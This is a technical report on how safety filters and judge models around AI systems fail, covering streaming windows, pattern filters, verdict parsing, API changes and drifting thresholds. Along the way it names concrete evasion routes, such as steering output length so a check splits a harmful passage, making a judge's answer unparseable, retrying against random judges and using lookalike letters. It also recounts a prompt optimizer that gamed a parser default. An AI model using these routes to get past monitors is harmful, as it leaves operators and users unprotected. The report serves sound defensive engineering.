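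Event sizes can change even when the provider changes nothing. Wildshire (2025) reported in *bug*, an entry in the NeMo issue tracker, that a very long answer arrived as a single chunk after a couple of seconds. The cause seemed to be Wildshire's customized prompts, because streaming worked again with the library's default prompts.

### How much overlap is enough

Larger events delay the checks but give each check more text, so a passage is less likely to be split across two of them.

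To see how likely, suppose each window consists of the last c tokens of the earlier text followed by s new ones, so it is s + c tokens long and starts s tokens after the window before it. Take a span of L tokens that the check can only recognize whole, and let i be the span's starting position in the latest window that contains its first token, counting from 0. Then i is at most s − 1, because any later token also belongs to the next window. The span ends at position i + L − 1 and the window at position s + c − 1, so the window holds the whole span if

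i ≤ s + c − L.

If L is at most c + 1, some window always contains the whole span, wherever the span starts. If L is larger than that but no larger than the window, no window contains the whole span for L − c − 1 of the s possible starting positions.

With an overlap of 50 tokens, every span of up to 51 tokens fits whole in at least one window, but an 80-token span has 80 − 50 − 1 = 29 starting positions per window where it gets split. In NVIDIA's diagram, each later window has 50 old tokens and 200 new ones, so the span is split at 29 of every 200 starting positions, or 14.5%. It is unclear from tgasser-nv's description whether the 200 tokens include the 50 retained ones. If they do, each window adds only 150 new tokens and the share is 29 of 150, about 19%.

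A classifier might still catch a harmful passage that has been cut if it recognizes the larger part. But these percentages hold only if harmful passages start at random positions, and an attacker who can steer the model could ask for an introduction of the right length to make a cut fall inside the passage.

Suppose an operator uses a model that sends six tokens per event, knows that the buffer counts events, and sets the batch to 33 events (198 tokens) and the overlap to 8 (48 tokens). The boundaries then cut an 80-token span about 16% of the time (31 in 198). If the provider switches to single tokens, perhaps to make the output look smoother, each window shrinks to 33 + 8 = 41 tokens and can't hold an 80-token span, though the logs would show more checks than before, all of them successful.

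Some configurations start with tiny windows. In the same pull request, tgasser-nv changed NVIDIA's example configuration for content safety from 200 and 50 to 5 and 1. If each event carries one token, the classifier judges six tokens at a time and is guaranteed to receive a span whole only if it is no longer than two tokens.

Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. In tgasser-nv's test, a long answer about London arrived in 977 chunks. Checking it in batches of 200 would take 5 checks, while batches of 5 would take 196. If each check wrongly blocked harmless text once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the safeguard would cut off about 0.5% of such answers with the large batches and about 18% with the small ones. Real checks are not independent, so the 18% figure is probably too high, but the small batches would still cut off more harmless answers.

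The safeguard can avoid most of this trouble by joining the text as it arrives and cutting it into its own pieces, measured in characters or in real tokens. The provider's event size then affects only when the checks run.

### Exact matching across boundaries

One method can check for fixed patterns without using windows. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes how the output filter of Bee, a product of the Singapore company HEOSSI, handles streams. Frost is HEOSSI's founder and chief technology officer.

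The filter's policy is an ordered list of rules. Each rule consists of two regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and applies once both have matched somewhere in the answer. If several rules apply at once, the filter uses the first in the list. When a new chunk arrives, the filter adds it to the answer so far, checks the rules, and forwards the chunk only if none applies. Otherwise it withholds that chunk and everything after it.

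The obvious way to check text that arrives in chunks is to search the whole answer again with every chunk. Frost uses this full rescan as the standard of correctness. The production filter instead keeps a finite automaton for each pattern, which in effect records how far every possible match has progressed. It advances each automaton one character at a time, so it never has to reread old text.

The main difficulty lies at the ends of words. In the notation Frost uses, `\bcolor\b` matches "color" as a whole word but not as part of "colors". Frost follows a rule that combines this pattern with `\bshape\b` through four chunks (␣ stands for a space):

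| Chunk | Answer so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `color` | `color` | For now | No | Forward |
| `s␣` | `colors␣` | No | No | Forward |
| `color␣` | `colors␣color␣` | Yes | No | Forward |
| `shape` | `colors␣color␣shape` | Yes | For now | Withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" may be a complete word, so the filter counts a provisional match. The "s" in the second chunk cancels it. In the third chunk, a space after "color" makes the match permanent. The fourth chunk completes the rule, so the user never receives that chunk. A filter that made the first match permanent would block an answer containing only "colors" and "shape", which a full rescan would allow.

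Overlapping windows can miss matches that the automaton catches, however large the overlap. For example, a pattern might look for "BEGIN", then any text on the same line, then "END". If an answer puts more text between the two words than the overlap can hold, the window that contains "END" no longer contains "BEGIN". The automaton still finds the match because it only needs to record that "BEGIN" has occurred and that no line break has followed.

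Frost proves that for every policy in the supported notation, every text, and every division into chunks, the automaton and the full rescan make the same decision at each chunk, up to and including the first block. The automaton reads one character at a time, so its state depends on the text so far and not on where the chunks began. At the end of each chunk, the filter checks what would match if the text ended there, so it finds the same matches as a rescan. Both methods apply the same rule to those matches and therefore make the same decision, and the argument repeats for the next chunk.

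The theorem compares two methods on the same division of the text. It does not imply that a text receives the same decision however the provider divides it. The example above contradicts Frost's claim that the method makes upstream tokenization irrelevant to the decision. Suppose "color " has already gone out and the model continues with "shapes". If "shapes" arrives in one chunk, the second pattern does not match and the answer goes through. If it arrives as "shape" and "s", the filter blocks the answer. Smaller events can therefore cause more false alarms.

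They cannot cause misses, because the filter's decision at the last chunk covers the complete answer, so the filter blocks everything that a check of the complete answer would block. To avoid the extra false alarms too, the filter could hold any chunk with a provisional match until the next character arrives.

To test the implementation, Frost generated 10,000 texts for the production policy and cut each one in 10 random ways. He added hand-picked matching examples, cut in two at every possible position, and repeated the test with a public sample policy. The Python automaton, the TypeScript automaton and the full rescan agreed at every chunk in all 201,998 cases. Random cutting takes little effort, and other vendors could use it as a routine test.

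Frost also timed the automaton against a rescan with Python's built-in pattern search, on a harmless answer of 16,384 characters:

| Characters per chunk | Automaton | Full rescan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

The rescan's running time depends on how much text it rereads. It reads about 16.8 million characters in total with 8-character chunks and about 2.1 million with 64-character chunks, and its running time also falls to one eighth. With 512-character chunks, there is so little rereading that Python's fast built-in search makes the rescan the faster method.

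Even the slowest time, 770 ms, is tolerable for a single user, since a model takes much longer than that to write 16,000 characters. An operator with little traffic could rescan the whole answer each time a piece arrives and get the same decisions without building an automaton. The guarantee comes from keeping all the text and deciding before release. The automaton lets an operator do this with little computation when many users stream at once.

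The guarantee covers patterns rather than meaning, so paraphrases get past the filter. Bee's policy contains only four rules, and the notation handles only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented characters, so words spelled with lookalike letters from other alphabets also get through. Frost presents the filter as a backstop and makes no claim about how much harmful text it catches.

Withholding only the chunk that completes a match also protects secrets poorly. If "4111 1111 1111 1111" arrives in four groups, the filter forwards the first three, which contain twelve of the sixteen digits. If it arrives digit by digit, the filter forwards fifteen, and anybody can calculate the last one because it is a checksum of the others. To protect a secret, the safeguard has to hold text back as soon as it might be the start of a match. For a pattern of at most 19 characters, like this card number with its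 spaces, the safeguard can do this by always holding back the last 18 characters until more text arrives or the answer ends.

### Classifiers for unfinished answers

Recognizing harmful meaning takes a trained classifier, and one trained on complete answers may judge a partial answer badly. *SentGuard* (2026) compares schedules for running the classifier. Checking after every token allows the fastest reaction, but it requires one classifier call per token, and the classifier often has to judge an incomplete thought. Checking the full response gives the classifier all the context, but by then it is too late to interrupt the answer.

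*SentGuard* checks after each sentence instead. While the model writes a sentence, the classifier judges the text before it, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The classifier is trained on conversations cut off at sentence ends, so it learns to judge unfinished answers. If the check takes no longer than the model needs to write a sentence, the display runs about one sentence behind. Because the checks follow sentence ends, the size of the provider's events should hardly matter. Program code and long tables have few sentence ends, though, so an operator would probably also want to limit the length of text between checks.

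*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful an answer's likely continuations are, so it can intervene before a violation appears. On a streaming benchmark, StreamGuard caught more unsafe responses than a comparable system trained to find the point where an answer turns harmful, and it caught them on time more often. It needs only the text, so a third party can run it on any provider's output. SIREN, by contrast, reads a model's internal representations, which closed providers don't share.

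None of these classifiers has a guarantee like Frost's. If a developer calls them once per event, their forecasts also depend on how the provider divides the text into events. The forecast after "You should kill" may be quite different from the forecast after "You should kill the frozen process", and the event size determines whether the classifier ever runs on the shorter text.

### Verdicts that arrive after the answer

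Some gateways do not intervene in a stream. Portkey forwards the model's pieces as they arrive and runs its output checks on the full response after the stream ends. It can deny a non-streamed response, retry the request or switch to another model, but it does none of these automatically for a stream, where the check results are only informational.

The application may not receive the check's result. Portkey sends it in an extra chunk after the `[DONE]` marker, so a client that stops reading at the marker will miss it. Portkey sends this chunk only if the developer has set the header `x-portkey-strict-open-ai-compliance` to false. The default is true, which means the application never receives the result, although the check still runs on every streamed answer. Developers who use Anthropic's message format cannot get the result through Anthropic's own library and have to send raw requests.

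Portkey documents all this clearly, but an operator could still test a blocking rule on non-streaming requests, see it work, and later turn on streaming. The rule would then block nothing, although the dashboard would still list it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Delay for the user | Guarantee | Effect of a new event size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffering the whole answer | The whole answer and one check | The check receives all the text before release | None |
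| Overlapping windows, checked before release | One batch and one check | Spans of up to c + 1 tokens reach the check whole | Changes the delay and the overlap if the buffer counts events |
| Persistent matching state | Almost none | The chunk that completes a fixed pattern does not go out | May add false alarms at word ends |
| Sentence-level classifier | About one sentence | None, only a measured success rate | Little |
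| Check after the stream, as in Portkey | None | None | None |

An operator can combine these methods, for example by running an exact-match filter for a few forbidden strings on every chunk and a classifier on every sentence. The two fail on different texts, and the filter adds almost no delay.

A safeguard can buffer the whole input to a tool call and check it once, with the full context, because an application normally cannot run the tool until the input is complete and usually nobody is reading it as it arrives. The only added delay is the check itself. An operator who has to stream the model's prose for speed can still hold back every email, payment and database command until the check is complete.

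## Reading a verdict from another provider's model

Holding back a tool call until the check finishes only helps if the safeguard can read the check's verdict. When the verdict comes from a judge model, it is text from a model that another company runs, and it may not follow the format that the safeguard's developers requested.

### From the prompt to the decision

Suppose a bank wants to stop people from using its support assistant to obtain other customers' data. A safeguard with a judge model would work as follows:

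1. The safeguard inserts the user's message into a prompt, such as "Does this message try to obtain another customer's data? Answer only with `{"verdict": "allow"}` or `{"verdict": "block"}`."
2. It sends the prompt to the judge's provider, along with settings such as the maximum length of the answer.
3. The provider returns a response that contains the raw answer in one of its content blocks.
4. A parser finds the answer and converts it into a value that the program can use.
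5. The safeguard forwards the message or blocks it.

The parser might look like this in Python:

```python
def read_verdict(response):
    try:
        text = response["content"][0]["text"]
        return json.loads(text)["verdict"]
    except (KeyError, IndexError, ValueError):
        return "allow"
```

The last line is the default branch, which runs whenever the parser cannot read the answer. The developer probably added it so that one odd answer wouldn't take down the whole assistant. Here is what the parser does with four responses to the same malicious message:

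| Response from the judge's provider | What happens in the parser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A text block with `{"verdict": "block"}` | The text is valid JSON | block |
| A text block with `My verdict: {"verdict": "block"}` | `json.loads` fails on the extra words | allow |
| A reasoning block, then a text block with `{"verdict": "block"}` | The first block has no `text` field | allow |
| A refusal with an empty `content` list | There is no first block | allow |

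The judge recognized the attack in the first three cases, but the parser discarded two of its verdicts.

A refusal is the most worrying case. A judge model has to read harmful text, which may trigger a refusal from the provider's own safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that this refusal arrives as a normal response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and `refusal` in its `stop_reason` field. It can come before any output, which leaves `content` empty, or partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises discarding any partial output.

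Refusals are therefore most likely for the messages that the safeguard most needs to block. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and the provider refuses to judge 20% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The parser then fails on a fifth of the harmful messages and lets them through, but its overall failure rate is only about 0.3%, which looks acceptable. If the judge catches 95% of the rest, d (the share of harmful text that the check recognizes) falls from 0.95 to 0.76. With the other two shares at 0.98 and 0.99 as before, protection falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

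With this parser, an attacker can also trigger the default branch by getting the judge to add a sentence before the JSON, which may be easier than tricking it into calling an attack harmless. A line such as "begin every answer with a greeting" might be enough.

Searching the answer for a keyword allows for extra words but can misread the verdict. For example, "I see no reason to block this" contains "block". If the judge answers "safe" or "unsafe", the Python test `"safe" in answer` is true for both.

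### API changes in 2026 that break judge calls

Developers have several ways to make a judge's answers predictable, and in 2026 providers withdrew some of them on their newer models.

| Change | Where it applies | Error? | How it can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced tool use | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all released in September | Yes | After the recommended repair, the judge may answer without calling the tool |
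| No sampling parameters | Anthropic's API version 2026-10-21, on every model | Yes | A gateway may drop the parameters |
| No log probabilities | GPT-6 Astra, released September 3 | Probably | The code may treat a missing probability as 0 |
| Reasoning before the answer by default | Claude Haiku 5.5, released October 7 | No | The parser reads the wrong block |

Errors are the better outcome here, provided that the safeguard doesn't catch them and let the traffic through.

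Forced tool use was a convenient way to get structured verdicts. The developer defines a tool that does nothing, such as `report_verdict`, and requires the model to call it, so the verdict arrives as a named field in the tool's input. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, the new model rejects such requests with a 400 error. The guide recommends letting the model choose whether to call the tool, and marking the tool as strict so that any input matches its schema.

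This repair replaces a visible failure with a possible silent one. The model can now choose to answer in prose instead of calling the tool, and Anthropic advises developers to say in the prompt when to use it. If the model does answer in prose, a safeguard that blocks a message only when it finds a bad verdict in the tool calls will approve the message. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says that this smaller model still accepts forced tool use but skips its reasoning when tool use is forced. A developer therefore can't have both a guaranteed tool call and a judge that reasons first.

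Sampling parameters control how randomly a model picks its next token. Developers of judges often set one of these, `temperature`, to 0 so that the same message nearly always gets the same verdict. Anthropic had already made any non-default value an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In API version 2026-10-21, it removed `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k` altogether. A developer can end up on this version without choosing it, because the new versions of Anthropic's client libraries released that day send it by default.

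The error does not occur if a gateway removes the parameters first. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter states that OpenRouter silently ignores all three on Claude Sonnet 5 and that the request still succeeds. The judge keeps working, but its verdicts on borderline messages may now vary between calls.

This variation helps an attacker who can retry. If the judge blocks a borderline message 80% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises the blocking rate to about 90% and lowers the attacker's chance over three attempts to 28%, at three times the cost. Storing the verdict for each exact text is cheaper, but the attacker can get around it by changing one character.

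Log probabilities show how likely each possible token was, according to the probabilities the model assigned. A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.35. Its written answer would most likely be "safe", but a cautious safeguard could use the probability instead and block anything above 0.3. OpenAI does not offer log probabilities or custom temperatures on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings from requests to any GPT-6 model unless they turn its reasoning off. They can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

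EvoLink, an API vendor, lists the settings as "Rejected" on Astra, which suggests that requests using them return an error. Somebody would then remove the settings to clear the error, and the safeguard would fail silently. If the code looks up the probability of "unsafe" and uses 0 when there is none, every message passes. Falling back on the model's written answer is better, but the message with a probability of 0.35 would still usually get through.

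Claude Haiku 5.5 is a natural choice for a judge because it is the cheap, fast model in the Claude family. It thinks by default, so `content[0]` may hold reasoning even if nobody has turned thinking on, and the API returns no error when this happens. At lower effort settings, the model can skip thinking on simpler requests. A developer who tests the safeguard with an obvious attack may therefore get the answer in the first block, while subtle attacks, which take more thought, produce a reasoning block that the parser cannot read.

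A low token limit can also cut off the verdict. Verdicts are short, so developers often set a low `max_tokens` for judges to save money. On Haiku 5.5, reasoning counts toward that limit, so a response can end after the reasoning and before any text. The model's new tokenizer also splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5's did. An explanation and verdict that took 180 tokens would now take about 234, so a limit of 200 would cut them off even without any reasoning.

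Haiku 5.5 also rejects prefill, where a developer writes the start of the model's answer, such as `{"verdict": "`, and the model continues from there. This change at least produces a 400 error.

Judge models may also refuse more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5, including cyber harm, biological harm and a general category that benign work can trigger. Anthropic offers a server-side fallback, in beta, that sends some declined requests to Sonnet 5. If a developer turns it on, Sonnet 5 will judge some of the more dangerous-looking messages in place of Sonnet 5.5. The fallback doesn't cover biological harm, and Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so a developer would have to program the retry.

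### What happened when parsers filled in a default

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a default value made a broken judge look better than a working one. The judge rated software quality from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt, and the system kept the version with the smallest average error.

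In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge returned prose without any of the expected fields, and the parser put in a 3 for every rating. The average error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it. (The paper also lists the incident among 13 events that its automatic checks stopped, which is hard to square with this account.)

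The improvement follows from the arithmetic. Suppose reviewers rate four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge is off by 2 points on average. Giving every program a 3 is off by only 1 point on average, although it uses no information about the programs.

A default in the opposite direction discarded good results. After another prompt change, the model being tested returned a list of findings, but the scoring script could handle only a single JSON object. The answers were valid and correct, but the script crashed, which either stopped the whole run or gave the prompt a score of zero, depending on the setup. The bank's parser would also crash on such a list, because its `except` line does not include the error that Python raises.

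In a third case, the default was in the code that prepared the reference labels. The code labeled a contract clause compliant if its metadata lacked a particular string, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to make it agree with the labels.

These are one practitioner's reports from offline evaluation, and a live safeguard usually has no optimizer searching for weaknesses. But operators also choose between judge prompts, often by counting complaints about wrongly blocked messages. If the parser defaults to "allow" when it cannot read an answer, a prompt that produces only unreadable answers would do very well in that comparison because it would never block a message.

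*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a similar failure in a live product, Loud Camel, which helps academics promote their research. A model scored a couple of dozen items for relevance, and one Sunday the results showed that none were relevant. The model had reached its token limit and stopped in the middle of its JSON. The parser tried to repair the output by collecting any name-value pairs it could find, at any level of nesting.

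A safeguard could make a similar repair when the judge's answer breaks off after `{"msg_17": {"harm": 0.9, "reason": "asks for`. The repair would return `{"harm": 0.9}`, which is valid JSON but has lost the message's ID. The safeguard would then look up `msg_17`, find nothing, and use a harm score of 0.

At Loud Camel, a second call to a model failed in the same way two days later, and a third failed the day after that. The outage lasted four days, during which the logs showed no errors and costs were normal. The developer's remedies were to stop the parser from returning inner fields as if they were outer ones, and to make the code that uses the result log a warning if the expected IDs are missing. Neither remedy requires a call to a model, so ordinary automated tests can cover both.

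### When the category numbers change

A parser can also extract an answer correctly but assign it the wrong meaning. Llama Guard, Meta's family of downloadable safety classifiers, outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the harm categories the message falls into. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, has 11 categories. Llama Guard 3, released three months later, has 14 in its main version. Meta inserted Defamation as S5, which moved the old S5 through S11 up by one, and added Elections and Code Interpreter Abuse at the end as S13 and S14.

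Consider a fiction website for adults whose operator wrote a policy for Llama Guard 2. It blocks S1 to S4, alerts the security team for S8, deletes the post for S9, shows a crisis helpline for S10, and allows S11. If the operator switches to Llama Guard 3 and keeps the policy, this happens:

| Content | Code in Llama Guard 2 | Code in Llama Guard 3 | What the old policy now does |
|---|---|---|---|
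| Violent crimes | S1 | S1 | Blocks it, as intended |
| Intellectual property | S7 | S8 | Alerts the security team |
| Indiscriminate weapons | S8 | S9 | Deletes the post, without an alert |
| Hate | S9 | S10 | Shows a crisis helpline |
| Suicide and self-harm | S10 | S11 | Allows it |
| Sexual content | S11 | S12 | Has no rule |

The worst result is that a suicidal user no longer gets the helpline, because suicide now has the code that used to mean sexual content, and the policy allows that code. A parser that checks only the format will accept every answer, since all of them are well formed. A quick test is also likely to pass, because most people would test with something violent, and the first four codes did not change.

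Llama Guard takes its list of categories as part of the prompt, and each version's standard template supplies the list. An operator could send the old list to the new model, but Meta trained the new model with the new numbers, so its answers might follow either numbering. It is safer to write the policy in terms of category names, keep a separate table of codes for each model version, and test one example per category before switching.

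### Remedies and what they leave exposed

Schema-constrained output deals with malformed answers. The developer sends a JSON schema, which describes the fields and the permitted values, and the provider prevents the model from generating any token that would violate it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON with the required fields and types, so extra words before the verdict are no longer possible. The exceptions matter a good deal for a judge, though:

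- A refusal takes precedence over the schema and still arrives with status 200.
- An answer that reaches its token limit may be incomplete.
- The model may change the capitalization of a permitted value, usually in the first letter of a word after a space. If the schema allows "needs review", the answer may be "needs Review", and an exact comparison fails without any error.
- The schema cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so a score meant to lie between 0 and 1 could come back as 7.

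The order of the fields can also matter. With the same grading criteria, Wahi found that the judge matched the reference ratings exactly on 28 of 54 software directories (51.9%) when it wrote its rationale before its score, compared with 23 (42.6%) when it wrote the score first. The evidence is fairly weak, because the gain over the original prompt was only three directories and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, but reordering the fields takes almost no effort.

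With Anthropic's schemas, a developer can accidentally put the verdict before the explanation. The API puts required fields before optional ones, whatever order the schema lists them in, so a required verdict comes before an optional explanation. Marking both as required fixes this.

Recent Claude models may refuse if the explanation field asks for their step-by-step reasoning, because Anthropic does not want them to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation, and to change the prompt if the model refuses, since it recommends no fallback model for this category of refusal.

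OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, returns typed answers from GPT-6 Luna and accepts up to 400 questions per request. It might suit safeguards well, but it ties the judge to one provider's special endpoint, and OpenAI already lists changes to review after a beta of only 16 days.

An explicit "unreadable" verdict covers the cases that a schema cannot. The parser for the bank could look like this:

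```python
def read_verdict(response):
    if response["stop_reason"] != "end_turn":
        return "unreadable"
    text = "".join(b["text"] for b in response["content"]
                   if b["type"] == "text")
    try:
        verdict = json.loads(text)["verdict"].lower()
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError, AttributeError):
        return "unreadable"
    return verdict if verdict in ("allow", "block") else "unreadable"
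```

This version first checks whether the judge finished normally, which catches refusals and truncated answers. It selects blocks by type, so it finds the verdict even when a reasoning block comes first. Of the four responses in the first table, it reads the first and third as "block" and reports the other two as unreadable. It also rejects any verdict that isn't on its list, including a new category code.

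The safeguard still needs a rule for whether to block or allow a message when the judge's verdict is unreadable, but it can first ask a second judge from another provider. In the example with refusals, only 0.3% of messages get an unreadable verdict, so the second judge adds little cost. About two thirds of those messages are harmful, compared with 1% of all messages. An unreadable verdict is therefore a reason to suspect the message is harmful, and treating it as "allow" discards that evidence.

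Marking a verdict as unreadable still only catches answers that look wrong. It cannot detect a judge that has become more lenient or a Llama Guard policy with the wrong numbers.

Operators can avoid depending on a provider by running a guard model on their own servers. Besides Llama Guard, they can use gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in two sizes under a license that lets anyone run and modify it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that these models apply a policy that the developer supplies with each request. Nobody can remotely retire or change the weights, and the operator decides which sampling parameters and log probabilities to use. No outside safety classifier can block the guard model from processing a harmful message.

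The operator then has to maintain the software that runs the model, and an update to that software could change the prompt template or the way it separates reasoning from the answer. The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason before they answer, so parsing their output takes the same care as parsing Haiku 5.5's. Fixed weights also aren't updated for new kinds of attack, so the operator will eventually want to upgrade. Upgrading would change the Llama Guard numbers, but the operator can choose when to do it and run the tests first. If a hosting company runs the guard model instead, the operator may lose that choice.

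## Score thresholds after the scoring model or the traffic changes

A program can read a score more easily than a judge's written verdict, because it only has to compare two numbers. But a threshold fits only the scoring model and the kind of text that the developers chose it for. When either changes, the safeguard keeps comparing valid scores with a threshold that no longer fits, without raising an error.

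### Choosing a threshold

Developers usually choose a threshold using texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. They run the scoring model on all of these texts and calculate the detection rate and false alarm rate for each possible threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so developers often decide how many false alarms users will tolerate and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

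Suppose harmful texts score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, with both sets of scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 1 for each. (These are raw scores. Many services convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a raw score of 1 typically becomes about 0.73.) With a threshold of 1, the safeguard detects 84% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 0.13% of harmless ones.

Now the provider updates the model, and every score falls by 0.7. For a million messages, of which 1% are harmful, the results are roughly as follows:

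| | Before the update | After the update | After, with the threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84% | 62% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,590 | 3,820 | 1,590 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 1,340 | 110 | 1,340 |
| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 86% | 98% | 86% |

The safeguard misses more than twice as many harmful messages as before, but complaints fall by more than 90%, so a team that watches only complaints won't notice the problem. Reviewing a sample of blocked messages won't reveal it either, because the blocks now look more accurate.

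If the scores had risen by 0.7 instead, false alarms would have increased eightfold and customers would have complained. A team that adjusts the threshold only after complaints will therefore correct for upward shifts but not downward ones, so its safeguard will probably become more lenient over a series of updates.

After the update in the example, the model still ranks the texts in the same order, so it can tell harmful texts from harmless ones as well as before. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores both rates. AUROC, a common benchmark measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the ranking, so the update would not change it.

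Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on real models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate. Then they replaced the language model with a later release without changing the probes or thresholds. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

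In one comparison, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, while AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973.

A third-party safeguard usually cannot read a closed model's activations, and the study tested only open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the large changes also came from replacing a base model with its chat version, a bigger change than a routine update. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a text classifier's threshold will fail, but it shows that ranking can survive an update that makes the threshold unusable. It also suggests that the worked example is slightly too simple. The shift in average score alone explained the new false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 test cases, and including the change in spread raised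 this to about 90%.

### What scoring services say about stability

OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration. This applies especially to `omni-moderation-latest`, the model name in its moderation guide, because it is an alias that OpenAI can point at a new version. A developer who wants the model to stay the same can request a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists one, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`.

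It is unclear whether the alias still points to that snapshot. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a new model for the alias in its changelog between March 2025 and late November 2026. This is some evidence that the model has not changed, since OpenAI does announce such changes for other aliases. In January 2026, for example, it pointed `gpt-realtime-mini` at a new snapshot and told developers which name to use for the old one. But OpenAI does not promise in its moderation guide to announce a change to this alias.

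The alias has mattered to more applications since June 4, 2026, when OpenAI added the option of returning scores with a generated answer. The guide's examples use `omni-moderation-latest` for this. OpenAI scores the model's input and output separately, including the arguments and outputs of tool calls but not the tools' names or descriptions. A threshold chosen for single messages may not fit an input that contains a long conversation.

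Recalibration might change what a score such as 0.8 means, as it did when OpenAI last changed its moderation model. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older documentation as warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities." OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* then introduced the omni model, with more harm categories and scores calibrated to reflect how likely a text is to match a category.

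New categories can increase false alarms even if the old scores stay the same. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation guardrail* compares the highest score in any category with a threshold, 0.5 by default. If the existing categories together raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless texts and a new one raises them on 0.2%, the total can reach 0.7% with the threshold unchanged.

Operators can also follow OpenAI's own yes-or-no verdict, `flagged`. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* does this by leaving the category thresholds empty. OpenAI then has to keep the cutoff in line with the model, which it is better placed to do than the operator. But the operator also has to accept OpenAI's judgment of what to block. Mozilla.ai's guardrail blocks a text if OpenAI flags it or its score is above the threshold, so OpenAI's verdict still provides some protection if the scores drift down.

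### Perspective, a scorer that changed and then closed

Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, has the best-documented history of drift. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a public set of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored in 2020. With the threshold still at 0.5, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic.

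The effect was larger at higher thresholds. The dataset had been built to include about 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, the number above 0.5 had halved, from about 50,000 to 24,947, but the number above 0.75 had fallen by 79%, to 5,228. Removals would therefore have fallen by a larger percentage on a website that removed only the worst comments than on one with a lower threshold.

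Pozzobon and colleagues had no human labels for these texts, so they could not tell how much of the drop was lost detection and how much was a reduction in false alarms. They also found large changes within a few months and no announcement that explained them. Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, had said that scores might change without notice. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that users could not pin a version, so an operator who noticed the drift could not return to an earlier one.

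Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct migration support. Copying the old threshold to another toxicity scorer would be a mistake, because a score of 0.8 need not mean the same thing on both scales. Until the shutdown, an operator can run both scorers on the same stored texts and find the new threshold that gives similar error rates. After that, only saved Perspective scores will be available. Hartmann and colleagues released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which may help operators who miss the deadline, though research datasets are a poor substitute for an operator's own traffic.

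### When the scorer stays the same and the text changes

A threshold can also fail when the traffic changes but the scoring model does not. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector's false alarm rate was between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. The curated prompts were presumably tidier than what people type.

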